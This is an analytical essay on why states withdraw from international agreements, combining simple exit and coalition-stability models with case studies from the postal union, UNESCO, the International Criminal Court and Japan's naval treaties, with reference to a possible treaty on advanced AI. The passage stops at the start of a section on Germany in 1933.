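The arguments fit into a single comparison. A state should leave if the value it expects outside, minus the losses that leaving itself causes, exceeds the value it expects inside plus the expected gain from reform. Future years count for less than the present one, so the comparison needs a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit today, and a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

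In symbols, with d as the discount factor, the state leaves if:

outside / (1 − d) − exit cost > inside / (1 − d) + p × reform / (1 − d)

Here "outside", "inside" and "reform" are yearly values, and p is the probability that the other members agree to the reform.

An invented example shows how the condition works. A state gets 4 a year inside the agreement and would get 6 a year outside, and its discount factor is 0.9. Leaving brings a one-time loss of 15. If the state stays, there is a probability p of a reform that would give it 1 more each year. Leaving is worth 60 − 15 = 45 and staying is worth 40 + 10p, so the state leaves if p is below 0.5.

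| Situation | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform has a 40% chance | 45 | 44 | Leaves |
| Reform has a 60% chance | 45 | 46 | Stays |
| 60% chance, and membership causes resentment worth 0.2 a year | 45 | 44 | Leaves |
| 60% chance, and others would follow it out, cutting the outside value to 5 | 35 | 46 | Stays |

The state gains 2 a year by leaving in each of the first three situations, but it stays in one of them. The other members can keep it in by making reform a little more likely. In the first situation, they would have to raise the chance of reform from 40% to above 50%. The state would leave if they refused or if it didn't believe their promise. This agrees with von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's view that exit usually follows failed bargaining.

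Resentment changes the result here only because the choice was already close. The calculation also assumes that resentment continues after the reform. If the reform ended it, resentment would lower the expected value of staying by 0.8 instead of 2. Staying would then be worth 45.2, and the state would narrowly stay. The decision can therefore depend on whether a government dislikes a particular rule or the whole agreement.

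The timing of reform can matter even more. Before it left UNESCO in 1984, the United States had asked in vain for voting rules that required the support of the main funders. An American official said the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform, but Lipscy finds that serious reform came only in 1999, about fifteen years later. In the invented example, a reform that began after fifteen years would be worth only about 2 today, even if it were certain. Staying would then be worth 42, so the state would leave.

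More patient governments aren't always more likely to cooperate either, because a state suffers the losses from leaving immediately but gains the benefits over many years. If its discount factor were 0.8, a benefit received every year would be worth only five times its annual value. Leaving would then be worth 15 and staying at least 20, so an impatient government would stay. Lieshout objects to using a constant discount factor because it makes cooperation look static. Constant yearly values are probably an even worse assumption for AI, where a government might expect most of the gain from leaving to come in the first two or three years.

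The schools mostly disagree about which of these numbers are large. A realist would lower the inside value if a rival was gaining more. Keohane expects high exit costs and useful services for members. A constructivist might add a cost for breaking an accepted norm or, as in the table, for staying in an agreement the government considers wrong. Lipscy looks at the outside value and how it affects the chance of reform. Negotiators can change some of the numbers, and scholars of "rational design" study how.

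The possibility of exit can also reduce an agreement's value to all its members. Helfer points out in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that states have less reason to invest in compliance if they fear that their partners will quit. A powerful member that keeps threatening to leave may therefore reduce the value of staying in for the others, and eventually for itself.

### Agreements that hold themselves together

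The outside value, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends on what the remaining members do. When an agreement limits something dangerous, every state benefits, including those that don't accept the limits. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* studies this problem for shared resources such as the climate and the ozone layer. If all countries cooperate, each one could do even better by dropping out while the others continue. No court can force countries to join, and members can withdraw, so the agreement has to be in each member's interest as it stands.

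Economists test whether an agreement is stable using two conditions that Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced in 1983 for cartels. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In each case, the state deciding assumes that the others won't change whether they belong.

As another invented example, suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restrains its AI development loses 1 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. If n states restrain themselves, each of them gets 0.3n − 1, while each of the others gets 0.3n. If only one, two or three states restrain themselves, they are worse off than if no state had. If four do, each of them gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so they are better off than with no restraint at all.

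The agreement is also stable with four members. If one left, the other three would each get −0.1 by continuing to restrain themselves, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.2, so it stays. A fifth state would get 0.5 as a member but 1.2 as an outsider, so it would not join, and would leave if it were already a member. If all ten states took part, each would get 2, for a total of 20. The stable agreement yields a total of only 8, most of which goes to the six states outside it.

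The four members are stable because each is pivotal, meaning that the agreement would end without it. A pivotal state can't benefit from the others' restraint after it leaves, so its outside value in the exit condition is what it would get without the agreement. The United States and China would probably both be pivotal in a treaty limiting the most advanced AI, since neither is likely to hold back for long while the other goes ahead. This would give each a reason to stay that a minor member lacks.

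Being pivotal also makes a state's complaints more dangerous to the agreement. Suppose biased terms raised one member's cost from 1 to 1.3. It would then get −0.1 from the agreement and would prefer to have none. Its exit would end the agreement, from which the other three members each gained 0.2. They could prevent this by paying it 0.05 each, which would leave all four better off than with no agreement. But they would have to believe the complaint. A pivotal state whose cost was really 1 could make the same complaint to get the same payment, and the others would have difficulty checking.

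The result also depends on what a leaver expects the other members to do. Chander and Tulkens (2005), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-enforcement*, contrast d'Aspremont's test with coalitional stability, which depends on whether a group of states could do better by breaking away together. They are sceptical of Barrett's attempt to give "self-enforcing" a precise meaning. In the example, if all ten states are members and each believes that the whole agreement would end if anyone left, a leaver would expect to drop from 2 to 0, so full membership would be stable. If it expected the other nine to continue, it would expect to get 2.7 and would leave. Members who want to keep a wide agreement together therefore have a reason to threaten to end it if anyone leaves, although they may be tempted to continue once someone does.

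Rival bodies also change what a state gains by leaving. Models of this kind often assume that states have only one agreement to sign. *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) relaxes that assumption. In its example, a single agreement with eight members would be unstable, since a member could raise its payoff from 1.4 to 2.1 by leaving while the other seven continued. Two separate agreements with four members each would be stable, since a state that left one would end it and receive only the 1.2 provided by the other group, compared with 1.4 if it stayed. In this simple model, a rival body could double the number of states under limits, but only if both bodies impose real limits. A rival that merely gave dissatisfied states somewhere to go would reduce that number.

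These examples treat all states as equally powerful and assume that outsiders do not harm members. The second assumption may be badly wrong for AI. If an unrestrained outsider could use its lead to threaten the members, each member would lose more by staying after another left. One exit could then end an agreement that would have survived ordinary free-riding.

### How to tell the theories apart

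The theories often predict the same behaviour. All of them can explain why a powerful state left an agreement that had become burdensome and unfair while its alternatives were improving. Cases in which only one of these conditions changed are more useful for distinguishing between the theories.

| What changes | Realists | Institutionalists | Constructivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival gains more, while the member's own gains stay the same | Exit becomes more likely, if it would improve the member's position against the rival | Little change | Depends on whether the member thinks the rival deserves the gains |
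| A good substitute appears | Exit becomes more likely if the substitute helps against a rival | The member demands reform, and leaves if the others refuse and the switch is worth the cost | Little change at first, if the member accepts the existing norms |
| Procedures become fairer, but nobody's gains change | No change | No change | Exit becomes less likely |
| The agreement has lasted for twenty years instead of two, with the same balance of power | Little change | Exit becomes less likely | Exit becomes less likely |

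The third row matters most for complaints of bias, but it is probably the hardest to observe, because fairer procedures usually lead to different decisions, which change what members gain. A researcher would need to find a reform that gave a dissatisfied state more respect or a better explanation but no better results.

The order of events can help show why a state is leaving. A state that uses exit as a form of voice will usually ask for something specific before it leaves and be open to returning if its request is met. A state that has a better alternative has less reason to negotiate, and may start building or joining that alternative before it announces its withdrawal. If relative gains are the cause, the complaint should follow a change in the rival's position, even when the member's own benefits have not fallen.

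Whether a departing state wants the other members to stay can also suggest why it left. A free-rider still benefits from the agreement, so it will hope the others stay. A state that left because the agreement was helping its rival will want the others to leave too, or at least won't mind if they do.

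## Does a sense of unfairness cause withdrawal, or only justify it?

Governments that leave an agreement often say it treated them unfairly. Unfairness may be their real reason, or a respectable excuse for leaving over something else. In four well-known disputes, the complaint usually had some basis in fact. But most states that shared it stayed, so a sense of unfairness rarely explains an exit by itself.

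### Why fairness might hold states in an agreement

In a 1999 article, the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguished three reasons for obeying a rule: coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. A driver may keep to the speed limit because a police car is behind her, because speeding burns fuel, or because she thinks the authorities have the right to set limits. On an empty road with free fuel, only a driver who accepts that right has a reason to slow down. Similarly, as constructivists expect, a state that accepts a body's right to make rules may remain a member after coercion and self-interest no longer give it a reason to. In practice these motives are hard to separate, because a state that stays usually has some of each.

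In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the lawyer Thomas Franck tried to explain why states usually obey rules that nobody can enforce. He argued that a rule pulls states towards compliance when it is clearly written, carries recognised signs of authority, treats like cases alike, and fits the accepted procedures for making rules. He later added that a fair rule must also share benefits and burdens justly. A state that complains of inspectors or judges applying a rule selectively is saying that like cases are not treated alike. If Franck is right, each inconsistent decision should weaken the rule's pull on members generally, not only on the state that lost.

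In 2006, Keohane, who had earlier explained cooperation by self-interest, and the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a standard for when an international institution deserves support. It must avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and keep to its own declared procedures and goals. They also wanted democratic states to go on consenting to it, and outsiders to have enough information to check its conduct. They set this standard below full justice because states that disagree about justice may still need common institutions. A government could therefore be right that an agreement is biased and still have good reason to support it. But this is a theory of what states ought to do, and governments may not follow it.

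Status theorists study a narrower grievance, resentment of a low rank. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko apply ideas from social psychology to China and Russia. They argue that a state seeking higher status will imitate the leading powers if it thinks they will admit it to their club. If the club is closed, the state may seek prestige in another field or compete with the leaders directly. Competition is more likely when the state thinks the ranking is illegitimate or could change.

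In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), Steven Ward argues that when states conclude they can't improve their rank however well they behave, this strengthens politicians at home who want to reject the international order and weakens those who want to work within it. One of his examples is Japan, which resented the limits on its navy between the world wars.

A state that resents its rank may refuse a concession that gives it most of the practical benefits it asked for, even though a state concerned only with material gains would accept it. Brazil may have done this when it refused a renewable seat on the League of Nations Council. But the permanent seat it wanted would also have given it lasting power, so the refusal doesn't prove that Brazil cared about rank for its own sake.

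### What researchers have tested

In *Procedures matter*, Albin and Druckman asked whether trade negotiators reach more effective agreements when they take justice into account. They distinguished procedural justice (how fairly the talks are run) from distributive justice (how fairly benefits and burdens are shared). Procedural justice was associated with more effective results in both large and two-party trade talks.

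They then applied the same method to 20 environmental negotiations concluded between 1911 and 2009, ten with two to four parties and ten with at least 20. Two coders who did not know the hypotheses read accounts of each negotiation and scored procedural justice on fair representation, fair treatment, transparency and freedom from pressure. For distributive justice, they looked at whether the parties relied on equality, proportionality, need or compensation. They scored effectiveness on how many issues the parties settled, how long they took, how many of them supported the result, how comprehensive it was and whether it produced joint gains.

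In the ten large negotiations, procedural justice and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fair representation alone had a correlation of 0.79 with effectiveness. In the ten small negotiations, the relationship between procedural justice and effectiveness was negative (−0.67) once the researchers controlled for distributive justice. Distributive justice had a moderate positive relationship with effectiveness in both groups.

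Ten cases are very few, and the same people scored both fairness and success. A coder who knew that a conference had ended well might have remembered its procedures as fairer than they were. Success at a conference is also the wrong outcome for predicting withdrawal, since a state can sign a comprehensive agreement quickly and leave it five years later. Research on peace agreements is more relevant because it measures how long they last, and it has found that those with more equal terms lasted longer. But parties to a civil war face very different choices from members of a treaty. The negative result in small negotiations is a reason not to assume that fairer procedures would help an AI treaty between the United States and China as much as one with 100 members.

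Survey experiments can isolate fairness better, because researchers can randomly vary how they describe the same organisation to different people. In a 2019 study in four countries, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg varied how democratic, expert-led and fair they said an organisation's procedures and results were. Both procedures and results affected how legitimate people thought the organisation was. However, the respondents were members of the public and weren't deciding whether to leave a treaty.

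Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ran experiments with American respondents on public support for withdrawal. They conclude that talk of leaving appeals to certain groups of voters if politicians tie it to the national interest. This gives a leader a reason to criticise an organisation in public, whatever he thinks of its procedures.

If legitimacy holds organisations together, they should weaken when they lose it. In *Global Legitimacy Crises*, Sommerer, Agné and colleagues tested this on 32 organisations between 1985 and 2020. They counted a period as a crisis when public criticism and protest were extreme compared with other periods, then looked at what happened to each organisation's resources, formal powers and ability to make decisions.

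Researchers expected crises to damage organisations, but found that organisations more often came out stronger. The World Bank's budget grew almost steadily for 30 years despite large protests around 2000. Of four prominent organisations whose budgets they compared, only the World Health Organization showed some sign of stagnation after its crisis. They suggest that a crisis can prompt officials to fix problems and supporters to defend the organisation.

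The findings of Sommerer and colleagues make it hard to argue that lost legitimacy generally destroys an organisation. They are weaker evidence on whether it drives out particular members, because the researchers count street protests as well as complaints by governments, and an organisation's budget can grow while one member prepares to leave.

### Why bias is a convenient complaint

A government risks little by alleging bias. Doing so lets it present its departure as a matter of principle, and may persuade other members not to penalise it. It also moves the argument from the state's conduct to the organisation's. Vabulas told Khan, in *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*, that states often use this tactic. After the other members of the Council of Europe suspended Russia, for example, Russia tried to recast its departure as a dispute about the organisation.

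Narlikar's *Fairness in International Trade Negotiations* finds that both rich and poor members of the World Trade Organization appeal to fairness in their speeches and proposals. If nearly every state makes this argument, a state's use of it is weak evidence of its motives.

An allegation of bias can be weak evidence of a real grievance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a departing state is equally likely to have a real grievance or to be looking for an excuse. Suppose also that 90% of states with a real grievance allege bias, as do 80% of states looking for an excuse. Hearing the allegation should then raise the observer's estimated probability of a real grievance from 50% to only 53%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) is about 0.53.

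Behaviour that is harder to fake is much more informative. Suppose the other members offer to correct the alleged bias, and that 60% of states with a real grievance would accept, but only 15% of those looking for an excuse would. If the state accepts, the estimated probability that its grievance is real rises to about 82%.

Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, takes the complaints more seriously. He finds that African governments often give detailed reasons for leaving treaties, and often allege unequal relations or double standards. When Uganda left the International Coffee Organization, for example, it objected that the organization listed Brazilian and Colombian types of coffee and put the rest under "Others". Zuccari sees these withdrawals as attempts to reshape unfair legal relationships, especially with former colonial powers.

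But Zuccari relies heavily on what governments say, and the timing in some of his examples suggests other motives. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, and accused it of acting under foreign influence. ECOWAS had imposed sanctions on all three after military coups. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the three juntas left partly to save face.

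The sceptical view that unfairness is only an excuse can also go too far. The excuse only works if its audience cares about fairness, so how often governments use it is some evidence that they do care. Reitberger (2012) argues that even great powers take fairness into account in international trade talks. A government can also have mixed motives, and leaders who started with an excuse may come to believe it.

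### How to separate a grievance from a pretext

Four questions help to show whether unfairness caused an exit:

- **Did the complaint come before the state's interests changed?** A complaint that appears only after an investigation or a lost vote looks like an excuse. But a government that sees trouble coming can start complaining early.
- **Did the state accept a remedy?** A state that wanted fairer treatment should stay or return when it gets it, even if the remedy brings it nothing else of value.
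- **Did it leave at a cost?** A government that gives up something valuable probably means what it says, unless leaving brings it a larger benefit at home.
- **Did equally aggrieved states stay?** If they did, the grievance may have been sincere, but it was not enough to cause an exit.

Four disputes give these answers:

| Dispute | Complaint came before interests changed? | Accepted a remedy? | Left at a cost? | Similar states stayed? |
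|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the Universal Postal Union, 2018–19 | Unclear, since the unfairness was also a financial loss | Yes | Did not leave | Yes |
| United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1982–83 | Yes | Yes | Suspended participation, at some risk to its own aims | Yes |
| United States and UNESCO, 1983–2026 | Yes in 1983, doubtful in 2017 and 2025 | Twice returned, both times with other motives too | Small financial cost | Mostly |
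| African states and the International Criminal Court, 2016–17 | Mostly yes, but not for Burundi | No clear case | Little for Burundi's leaders | Nearly all |

### The postal union: a grievance with a price

The Universal Postal Union requires the postal service that sends a parcel to pay the one that delivers it. China paid lower rates than richer countries under the union's formula, so sending a small parcel to an American address could cost less from China than from within the United States. American retailers and members of Congress had complained about this for years before President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the union.

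The members met in Geneva in September 2019 and rejected a proposal to let every country set its own delivery rates immediately. They then agreed that countries receiving very large amounts of mail could set their own from July 2020, with others following later. The United States accepted this compromise and stayed.

The American complaint was specific, and the United States stopped threatening to leave when the other members dealt with it. But the same reform made the rates fairer and saved American money, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. Other countries that imported many small parcels also lost money under the old rates but did not give notice of withdrawal. As a large importer, the United States could make a more frightening threat, because its departure would have disrupted mail around the world.

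### The atomic agency: a remedy with no material gain

In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. At the annual conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 1982, a narrow majority voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out. The United States then suspended its participation in the agency and held back money while it reviewed its membership. It never gave formal notice of withdrawal.

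The United States resumed its participation in 1983, after the agency's director general, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel remained a full member. This assurance restored a procedural principle but gave the United States no money, votes or technology. American interests in the agency had not changed before the walkout either. The United States relied on the agency's inspectors to check that other countries were not diverting nuclear material to weapons, so a long absence would have damaged its own policy.

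Of the four disputes, this one gives the best evidence that a great power can act on a procedural complaint. But loyalty to an ally is an obvious alternative explanation. The United States might have cared much less if the conference had rejected the credentials of a country it disliked. Other Western governments protested against the vote and went on taking part. The United States also had much to lose by leaving, which probably explains why a modest assurance was enough.

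### UNESCO: the same complaint under different presidents

The United States gave notice to UNESCO at the end of 1983 and left a year later. According to Euronews's Arabic-language *Israel Welcomes the Move* (2025), the United States alleged that UNESCO was biased against the West and that its programmes were too politicised. American officials had objected to both since the 1970s, years before the decision to leave. The United Kingdom also left, but most Western members stayed, including some that shared the criticism.

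When the United States returned to UNESCO in 2003, it acknowledged the organization's budget cuts and hiring changes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that the United States also wanted international support for the Iraq war and the "war on terror". President Bush had announced the return in his September 2002 UN speech on Iraq, about three years after serious reform began. Reform may have made the return acceptable, but the war seems to explain its timing better.

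A different dispute began in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. NE Global's *United States to Again Withdraw from UNESCO* explains that American law prohibits funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine. The United States, which had been paying about 22% of UNESCO's budget, stopped paying its dues and lost its vote in 2013. It gave notice of a second withdrawal in 2017. *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO* (Nauert, 2017) gives the reasons as mounting arrears, the need for fundamental reform and continuing anti-Israel bias.

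Leaving stopped the United States' arrears from growing, so its second exit had a financial benefit as well as a political motive. Canada, Germany and Australia had also voted against admitting Palestine, but they stayed. No similar law forced them to stop paying their dues, so they did not build up arrears. Israel, which had a more direct grievance, left at the same time as the United States.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears. The Biden administration returned even though its predecessor had called the organisation biased and the main complaint, Palestine's membership, had not been resolved. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the administration recognised improvements in management and finances, and that it wanted a say over global standards instead of leaving China more influence.

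Two years later, the United States announced that it would leave again. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization*, Bruce (2025) objected to Palestine's membership, to "divisive social and cultural causes" and to the UN's development goals. The withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

According to The Art Newspaper (2025), UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, replied that the American reasons were the same as seven years earlier, even though the situation had changed profoundly and political tensions had receded. The French Foreign Ministry's *United States' withdrawal from UNESCO* (2025) said reforms begun in 2018 had strengthened consensus inside the organisation. Neither is neutral, since Azoulay was defending her own record and France hosts UNESCO's headquarters. But the most obvious change between the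 American return in 2023 and the notice of withdrawal in 2025 was the change of president.

The 2025 statement also contained no request that UNESCO could meet to keep the United States in, whereas the United States had asked for specific voting reforms before leaving in 1984. The financial cost of exit had also fallen for both sides. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) note in *Here We Go Again* that the American share of the overall budget was down to 8%, because UNESCO had deliberately reduced its dependence on the United States after the second exit. They expect the larger loss to be political. A White House spokesperson accused UNESCO of pro-China bias, yet China had become the largest contributor to its regular budget while the United States was away. China also stands to gain more influence over UNESCO's work, including standards for AI in education.

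### The criminal court: one grievance, very different motives

South Africa, Burundi and the Gambia notified the United Nations in late 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court. South Africa objected to "inequality and unfairness" in the Court's practice, citing its focus on African states and its relationship with the UN Security Council. The Gambian information minister accused the Court of persecuting Africans, especially their leaders.

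African governments had made this complaint for years, but the three states had different reasons to act on it. The Court had issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009. When he attended an African Union summit in South Africa in June 2015, the Court's rules required the South African government to arrest him, but the government's agreement with the African Union required it to respect his immunity. The government let him leave and later complained about these conflicting duties in its notice of withdrawal. South Africa's own leaders faced no charges, so it was not withdrawing to protect them from prosecution.

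Burundi is a more suspicious case, because the Court's prosecutor had begun to examine violence there a few months before the government decided to leave. The Gambia's government may also have wanted protection. Zuccari cites the legal scholar Manisuli Ssenyonjo, who thinks one of its main aims was to help officials, including sitting heads of state, escape possible investigation.

South Africa and the Gambia both cancelled their withdrawals from the International Criminal Court in early 2017 for domestic reasons, not because the Court had offered a remedy. South Africa's High Court had ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. In the Gambia, a new president had just replaced Yahya Jammeh, whose government had given the notice. Of the three states that gave notice in 2016, only Burundi left, on 27 October 2017.

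Zuccari argues that the withdrawals partly achieved their aim, because the Court has since opened investigations in countries such as Afghanistan, Myanmar, the Philippines and Ukraine. Some of these investigations concern crimes committed long before 2016, which he thinks may indicate a change of strategy. He also lists Georgia, but the Court's judges authorised that investigation in January 2016, before any of the three withdrawal notices, so the Court was already investigating outside Africa. The war in Ukraine would probably have led to an investigation even without the withdrawals.

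According to Vabulas, most research finds no bias by the Court against Africa once it accounts for the kind and severity of the problems in each country. These studies compare how the Court treats different situations, so they don't test South Africa's objection about the Security Council. The United States, Russia and China are not members of the Court, but each can block the Council from referring a case to it. A state could reasonably call this unfair even if the Court's prosecutors chose every case impartially.

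Vabulas adds that about 80% of Africans surveyed want their countries to stay in such bodies, partly because they have no other recourse at home. When a country leaves, its citizens therefore lose a source of protection, while leaders who fear prosecution may gain some. Leaving does not always protect those leaders. The Philippines left in 2019 during an examination of President Duterte's "war on drugs", but Duterte still had to answer to the Court.

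Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso announced in September 2025 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, accusing it of neo-colonial repression and selective justice. By December, the Court still had not received formal notice of withdrawal.

Of the International Criminal Court's 34 African members in 2016, only three gave notice of withdrawal, and only one of those left. Even Kenya stayed, although its government was openly hostile to the Court, which had charged its president and deputy president. Those prosecutions had collapsed by the time the three gave notice, so Kenya's leaders had less to gain by leaving.

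## What happened in arms agreements that a power called unequal or biased?

Japan, Russia and North Korea each left an arms treaty they had called unequal or biased. Germany walked out of talks meant to replace such a treaty, and Iranian politicians are now threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). These cases are a closer comparison for a treaty on advanced AI than exits from a postal union or a cultural body, which mostly risk money and embarrassment. Arms agreements limit what a state can defend itself with, as an AI treaty might.

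### Japan and the naval ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that its five members could own. The United States and Britain got 525,000 tons each and Japan got 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each.

Japan's navy had wanted at least 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% larger than the defending fleet to win (Oh, 2025, *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*). At 70%, the American fleet would be about 43% larger than Japan's, which was below that threshold. At 60%, it would be about 67% larger, so under the planners' assumption the United States could expect to win.

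In return, Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, demanded a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific islands, and the other powers agreed to a modified version. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, this improved Japan's odds against an American fleet, which would be weaker after crossing the ocean without forward bases to resupply it.

Many Japanese officers never accepted the bargain. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who was no relation to the chief delegate, swore that war with America had started on the day Japan agreed to 60%. He later argued that a sovereign state had a right to a fleet as large as anyone else's. The ratio also became associated with racial insults. In 1919 the United States and the British Empire had blocked a Japanese proposal for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations Covenant, and in 1924 the US Congress banned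 Japanese immigration.

Japan also had a fair complaint about procedure, although few Japanese knew of it at the time. American code-breakers read Japan's diplomatic cables during the 1921–22 conference, which helped the Americans judge what Japan would accept. Herbert Yardley, who had run the code-breaking office, revealed this in a book in 1931.

Japan bargained for better terms before it left the naval treaties. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit smaller warships, mainly because the Americans and British quarrelled over cruisers. At London in 1930, Japan won the right to 69.75% of American strength in these smaller ships overall. It was allowed little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential in battle. But the United States agreed to delay building its own heavy cruisers, so Japan would have 72.2% of American strength in them in 1935,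 after which its share would decline.

The London treaty set off a fierce struggle in Tokyo. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi argued that Japan could not win an arms race, and he needed the emperor's support to overcome Kato Kanji's opposition. The Japanese press and public welcomed the treaty at first. But six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for it, a nationalist shot him, and Hamaguchi died in 1931. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. Over the next two years, the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out senior officers who had supported naval limits.

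By then Japan was in conflict with the other naval powers. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and in March 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League of Nations. In talks at London in late 1934, it demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for the three largest navies. Papers Past's *Japan to Act* reports that Japan's ambassador in Washington, Saito Hirosi, said his country would scrap half its navy in exchange.

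The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), rejected the principle in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, arguing that states with different defensive needs could have equal security but not equal armaments. The United States and Britain had to defend interests in several oceans, so a low, equal limit would have given Japan the strongest fleet in the western Pacific. Japan's offer to scrap half its navy was therefore less generous than it sounds.

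On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired on 31 December 1936. Japan had first asked the other signatories to give notice jointly, but none agreed, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Under Article XXIII, notice from one signatory ended the treaty for all, so this was not strictly the withdrawal of one member. Japanese delegates also walked out of a later naval conference in London in January 1936.

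The other powers did not try to punish Japan for using its legal right. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, American diplomats advised Hull against punishing Japan and described its breach of a separate treaty on China as the illegal act. But Japan's stance had already made agreement harder. In November 1934, officials in Washington expected Britain to stop looking for a technical compromise, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

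Leaving turned out badly for Japan. The freeze on Pacific fortifications ended with the treaty, so Japan lost the concession it had received for accepting 60%. The United States could also build far more ships. According to a Japanese account hosted by ibiblio, Navy Minister Shimada told Japan's leaders on 1 November 1941 that the navy had a good chance in the early stages of a war, but that shortages and weak industry would begin to hurt its chances if the war reached a third year. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, half the treaty ratio Japan had resented.

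### Why Japan stayed for twelve years

Japan stayed in the Washington Naval Treaty as long as it did partly because it could not lawfully leave any earlier. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last at least until the end of 1936, and a state that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice two days before the deadline. But these terms don't explain why Japan accepted further limits in 1930, when it was free to refuse them.

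Money explains more of Japan's decision to accept a 60% ratio to the American fleet. Kato Tomosaburo said in December 1921 that only the United States could lend to Japan, and that Japan could not keep up with further American naval expansion. Oh reports that arms fell from 47.8% of government spending in 1920 to 28.4% in 1930. American naval officers understood at the time that Japan had to attend the Washington conference to avoid isolation and the domestic dangers of excessive naval spending, according to an assessment reproduced in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922). Without an agreement, the Americans could have built a much larger fleet, so 60% was probably better for Japan than no agreement.

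Steven Ward's theory that denying a state status strengthens its hardliners fits the 1930s, when Japan's moderates lost power to men who resented the country's rank. Oh objects that it doesn't fit the 1920s. The clearest racial insults came in 1919 and 1924, yet Japan joined the naval treaty after the first and accepted the London terms after the second. In his view, civilian and naval leaders saw membership in the great-power club as a source of status and were willing to accept a smaller fleet in return. This consensus survived the insults but collapsed when the Depression discredited the people who held it.

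A related theory by Rohan Mukherjee deals directly with closed and biased institutions. In Oh's summary, it predicts that a rising power will respond in one of four ways:

| Institution | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Cooperates | Tries to rewrite the rules on more equal terms |
| Closed | Tries to widen the criteria for leadership | Challenges the institution |

Mukherjee thinks Japan's policy changed more than once in the 1920s as the naval system became less open and less fair. Oh replies that the conferences of 1922, 1927 and 1930 were about equally open and fair, and that Japan was willing to accept limits at all of them. If Oh is right, Japan became much more hostile to the system after 1930 without a matching change in how the system treated it.

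Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that opposing the limits was rational for the navy, whose job was to worry about defence. In Fatton's account, the failure was in Japan's political system, which let the navy impose this view on a government that should have put diplomacy first. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace how the navy's opposition grew through the 1920s.

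Strategy also helps explain the date. Under the London terms, Japan's share of heavy cruisers was due to fall after 1935. In 1934 the US Congress also approved more than a hundred new ships to bring the American fleet up to its treaty limits. Japan had benefited while the American fleet was below those limits.

These explanations are hard to separate because each predicts a demand for parity. In a review of Ward's book, Kanti Bajpai objects that Ward can't say how much weight status deserves compared with material motives (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019, *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*). The Americans faced the same problem in November 1934, when Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, blamed Japanese hostility to the ratio on the American immigration ban. President Roosevelt called this a "smoke screen". He had some reason for suspicion, since Matsudaira had himself negotiated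 the 1930 compromise, six years after the ban.

Japan's official statements also deserve suspicion. In his message, Saito promised that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy and wanted a new treaty that was "just, fair and adequate". But two months earlier, the naval staff had requested designs for the giant *Yamato*-class battleships. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called Japan's claim to be acting for peace "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy".

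The resentment was probably real but probably didn't cause the exit by itself. Kato Kanji's faction made much the same complaint for twelve years, but over that time its opponents lost power and the strategic value of staying fell. Oh's emphasis on the Depression is persuasive about the public mood, but it can't show that the navy would have accepted the ratio in a prosperous Japan.

### Germany in 1933: a concession that failed

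The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The treaty presented these limits as a first step towards general disarmament, so Germans had a clear basis in the text when they complained that the other powers had not disarmed too.

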